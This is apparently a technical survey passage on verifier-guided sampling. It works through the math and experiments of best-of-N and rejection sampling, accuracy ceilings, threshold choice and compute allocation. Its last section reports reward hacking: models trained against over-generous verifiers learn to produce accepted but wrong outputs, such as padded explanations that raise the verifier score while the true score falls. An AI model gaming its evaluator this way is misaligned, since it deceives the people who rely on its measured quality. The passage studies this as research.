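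mFπ / (mFπ + F(1 − π)) = mπ / (mπ + 1 − π)

F cancels, so extra compute can't raise accuracy above this limit. With π = 0.2, a slope of 10 gives a limit of 2 / 2.8, or about 71%, and a slope of 2 gives 0.4 / 1.2, or about 33%.

The slope measures how much more likely a correct solution is than a wrong one to score at the very top of the scale. It multiplies the generator's odds of being right. At π = 0.2 those odds are 1 to 4, and a slope of 10 turns them into 10 to 4. Reaching 95% accuracy would take a slope of 76. On a harder problem with π = 0.02, a slope of 10 limits accuracy to 17%.

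If some correct solutions outscore every wrong one, the curve starts above zero and accuracy can reach 100% with a finite number of samples. For example, if 10% of correct solutions do so and π is 0.2, finding one with a threshold that accepts only those solutions takes an average of 1 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 50 samples.

Many verifiers give their highest score to both correct and wrong solutions, so the ceiling is the precision at that score. If a verifier gives 0.99, its highest score, to 40% of correct solutions and 3% of wrong ones, the ceiling at π = 0.2 is 77%. Rejection sampling reaches it after about ten samples on average, and no stricter threshold is available.

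### Comparing the two methods

Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples if the ROC curve is concave. A concave curve never gets steeper from left to right, so a higher score never indicates a lower chance of being correct.

With a perfect verifier and a probability π = 0.2 that each sample is correct, rejection sampling draws five samples on average and always returns a correct solution. Best-of-five also draws five samples but succeeds only 67% of the time, because sometimes all five are wrong. Rejection sampling does better because it draws fewer samples when a correct one comes early and more when it comes late, while best-of-N always draws N.

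Best-of-N is often more practical, though, because its samples can be generated in parallel and its compute budget is known in advance. Rejection sampling may run for a long time on a hard problem, so a real system needs a cap on attempts and a rule for what to do when no sample passes.

The advantage disappears as compute grows. If the ROC curve is smooth near its starting point, both methods approach the same limit, so switching methods can't get a system past that limit.

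### Why small budgets don't predict large ones

At small sampling budgets, the result depends mostly on how the verifier handles solutions with low and middling scores, while at large budgets it depends on the few solutions with the highest scores. A verifier can therefore do well at small budgets and poorly at large ones, or the reverse.

The accuracy of best-of-two depends on the verifier only through its AUROC:

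π² + 2π(1 − π) × AUROC

Two verifiers from the earlier discussion of ROC curves had an AUROC of 0.80. One ranked four of five correct solutions above all the wrong ones. The other gave its highest score to a wrong solution and ranked the five correct ones just below it. The table assumes that π = 0.2 and that each sample, correct or wrong, is equally likely to get any of the five scores for its type.

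| Samples | Correct solutions at the top | Wrong solution at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 50% | 33% |
| 8 | 75% | 22% |
| 16 | 94% | 6% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Someone who tested only one or two samples couldn't tell these verifiers apart, but with 32 samples, one is almost always right and the other is almost always wrong.

The second verifier's ROC curve isn't concave. When the curve is concave, best-of-N accuracy never falls as N grows, but how much it will improve is still hard to predict. Dorner and colleagues show that results up to a given budget are usually compatible both with no further improvement and with eventual perfect accuracy.

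Accuracy can also fall when wrong solutions merely have more variable scores, as Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) explain in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest score among the correct solutions beats the highest score among the wrong ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the averages matter most when N is small and the spreads matter most when N is large. The wrong solutions catch up at roughly

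N = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If correct solutions score 1.5 points higher on average but the scores of wrong solutions have a standard deviation 0.5 points larger, this happens at about 90 samples. With more samples, accuracy falls towards zero because the ROC curve's slope is zero at its starting point.

This pattern is common in practice. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Correct responses had higher average scores, but wrong ones often had more widely spread scores. Their method fits two bell curves to the scores of the samples drawn so far, without labels, and stops sampling once it has passed the estimated crossing point. With the reward model most affected by this problem, the method improved accuracy on the datasets where best-of-N got worse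 with more samples. The method assumes that the higher-scoring group is correct, so it can't help when that group is wrong.

### Experiments on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues tested their formulas with Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and verifiers. Each verifier reasoned in writing and then rated a solution from 0 to 10. In most experiments, the score was the average of five ratings.

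They sampled and scored 1,000 solutions for each of a few GSM8K questions, estimated the ROC curves, and compared the predicted accuracy with simulated runs of both methods. The predictions matched very closely, but the simulations reused the solutions that had produced the curves. The match therefore confirms the formulas but doesn't show how well a small labelled sample would predict new results.

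On one question, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, several verifiers gave almost the same best-of-N accuracy up to three samples and then diverged, so extrapolating from small N can be unreliable. On another question, rejection sampling beat best-of-N even though one verifier's curve wasn't fully concave.

They then ran both methods on the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. Rejection sampling stopped after 25 attempts, and a problem with no accepted solution counted as wrong. Rejection sampling did better than best-of-N at small budgets, but the gap closed at larger ones. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed equally well with few samples, but their performance clearly diverged as the number of samples grew. The theory covers one problem at a time, and these results are evidence that its main conclusions also hold on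 average across a dataset.

### Choosing the threshold for a fixed number of samples

A system often has a fixed budget of N samples and has to return something from among them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of success when the system picks at random from the accepted solutions and counts as failing if it accepts none:

success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a = Tπ is the chance that a sample is correct and accepted, and s = Tπ + F(1 − π) is the chance that it is accepted at all. The first factor is the accuracy of accepted solutions, and the second is the chance that at least one sample passes. A stricter threshold usually raises the first and lowers the second.

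The table applies this formula to the trivia verifier's error rates, again with π = 0.2.

| Threshold | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.500 | 18% | 28% | 37% | 41% | 41% |
| 0.881 | 15% | 27% | 44% | 74% | 76% |
| 0.974 | 11% | 20% | 35% | 76% | 87% |

The best threshold gets stricter as the number of samples, N, grows. With one sample, any filter lowers the success rate, because a rejected correct solution has no replacement. But if returning a wrong answer is worse than returning nothing, a strict threshold can be right even for a single sample.

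Iyengar found the same pattern with software agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. With one attempt per issue, filtering patches through a language-model verifier at a threshold of 0.5 reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best plan was to use no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

With at least two attempts, returning the highest-scoring patch did better than every tested threshold. This is consistent with the advantage of rejection sampling, because the threshold method here always used all its attempts and ignored score differences among accepted patches. On MATH-500, picking the solution with the highest combined score from a set of verifiers gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% using accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, however,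 it gave about 43%, compared with 46–49% from a single judge call.

### Dividing compute between sampling and verifying

The formulas above apply to a single problem, and using a dataset's average rates in them can give very misleading results. Llama-3-8B solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution to 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems.

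This mix of easy and hard problems also makes solutions accepted on later attempts less likely to be correct. Suppose a generator solves half its problems 80% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones. Of the solutions accepted on the first attempt, 93% are correct. By the tenth attempt, almost all the problems still without an accepted solution are hard ones, and only 29% of newly accepted solutions are correct.

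Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original unit tests from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the ground truth. When a false acceptance did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even with free compute. For some models, the best limit was zero when false acceptances were harmful enough. Although these verifiers were not language models, the argument applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong solutions.

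More sampling may not let a weak generator match a strong one. If 85% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct and the strong model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, the weak model can't match it by sampling more. Zhou and colleagues found that verification with a fixed verifier, GPT-4o, helped most with weak to medium-strength generators, whose errors are easier to catch.

Collecting more verdicts per solution helps only if it lowers false acceptances relative to true ones. Iyengar compared one judge call with the majority vote of nine calls, drawn from eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, because most of the judges accepted many of them, and the success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, using nine calls lowered false acceptance by a quarter and raised the success rate by 1.2 points with four samples and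 4.8 points with 64.

Because the best choice depends so much on the material, Iyengar recommends a small labelled pilot. The developer draws several solutions to each problem in a set, labels them, records the verifier's verdicts, and uses the success formula to compare plans. The pilots typically had 32 samples per problem. On new problems, the best version of the method came within 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model or always using nine judge calls, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

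The method only needs to rank the plans correctly. Its predicted success rates could be off by several points without much harm, because most of the error affected all the plans equally. It assumes that samples for the same problem are independent, so near-duplicate solutions could cause it to overestimate how well large budgets perform.

If the system picks at random among accepted solutions, it can stop at the first acceptance without losing accuracy. On programming problems, this saved 5–25% of the budget, which the system could use for unsolved problems.

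The experiments also show that resetting the threshold can help when the generator changes. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from the 8B model. After Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 accepted the 70B model's wrong answers more often.

### When the generator adapts to the verifier

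Best-of-N selects high-scoring mistakes from the generator's outputs, while training also changes what the generator writes. Suppose 1% of wrong solutions have a feature that the verifier always accepts, and the verifier accepts 1% of the rest. Its measured false acceptance rate is about 2%. If training makes the feature appear in half of the wrong solutions, the rate rises to about 50%, even though the verifier and its threshold are unchanged.

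Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Dorner and colleagues show mathematically that as this penalty shrinks towards zero, the best possible trained model's distribution of solutions approaches that of rejection sampling, so the same ceiling may apply to training. With no penalty, a model that always gives the same wrong but accepted solution would earn the full reward, so training can also end well below that ceiling.

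Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, observed this kind of divergence on a task where they could compute the true score exactly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. One verifier was too generous because it checked whether the cited reasons were enough to justify the decision, but not whether they were all relevant. The model learned to pad its explanations, and the verifier's average score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

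In the original experiments, over-generous verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as over-strict ones at the same rate of ranking errors. Over-generous verifiers also did more damage in further runs, but the amount of damage varied too much to rely on the exact ratio. A language-model judge, though imperfect, did about as well as the exact score because its errors mostly left better explanations ranked above worse ones.

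Error rates measured on ordinary solutions can therefore understate the risk. Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all published rates come from fixed sets of outputs, and that researchers haven't yet directly measured how much these rates understate the risk during reinforcement learning. A developer can check for this by periodically labelling a fresh random sample of the solutions accepted during training, or of the answers that best-of-N returns. If the pilot predicted five wrong solutions per 100 accepted and the new sample has 15 per 100, the old threshold no longer gives the expected precision.
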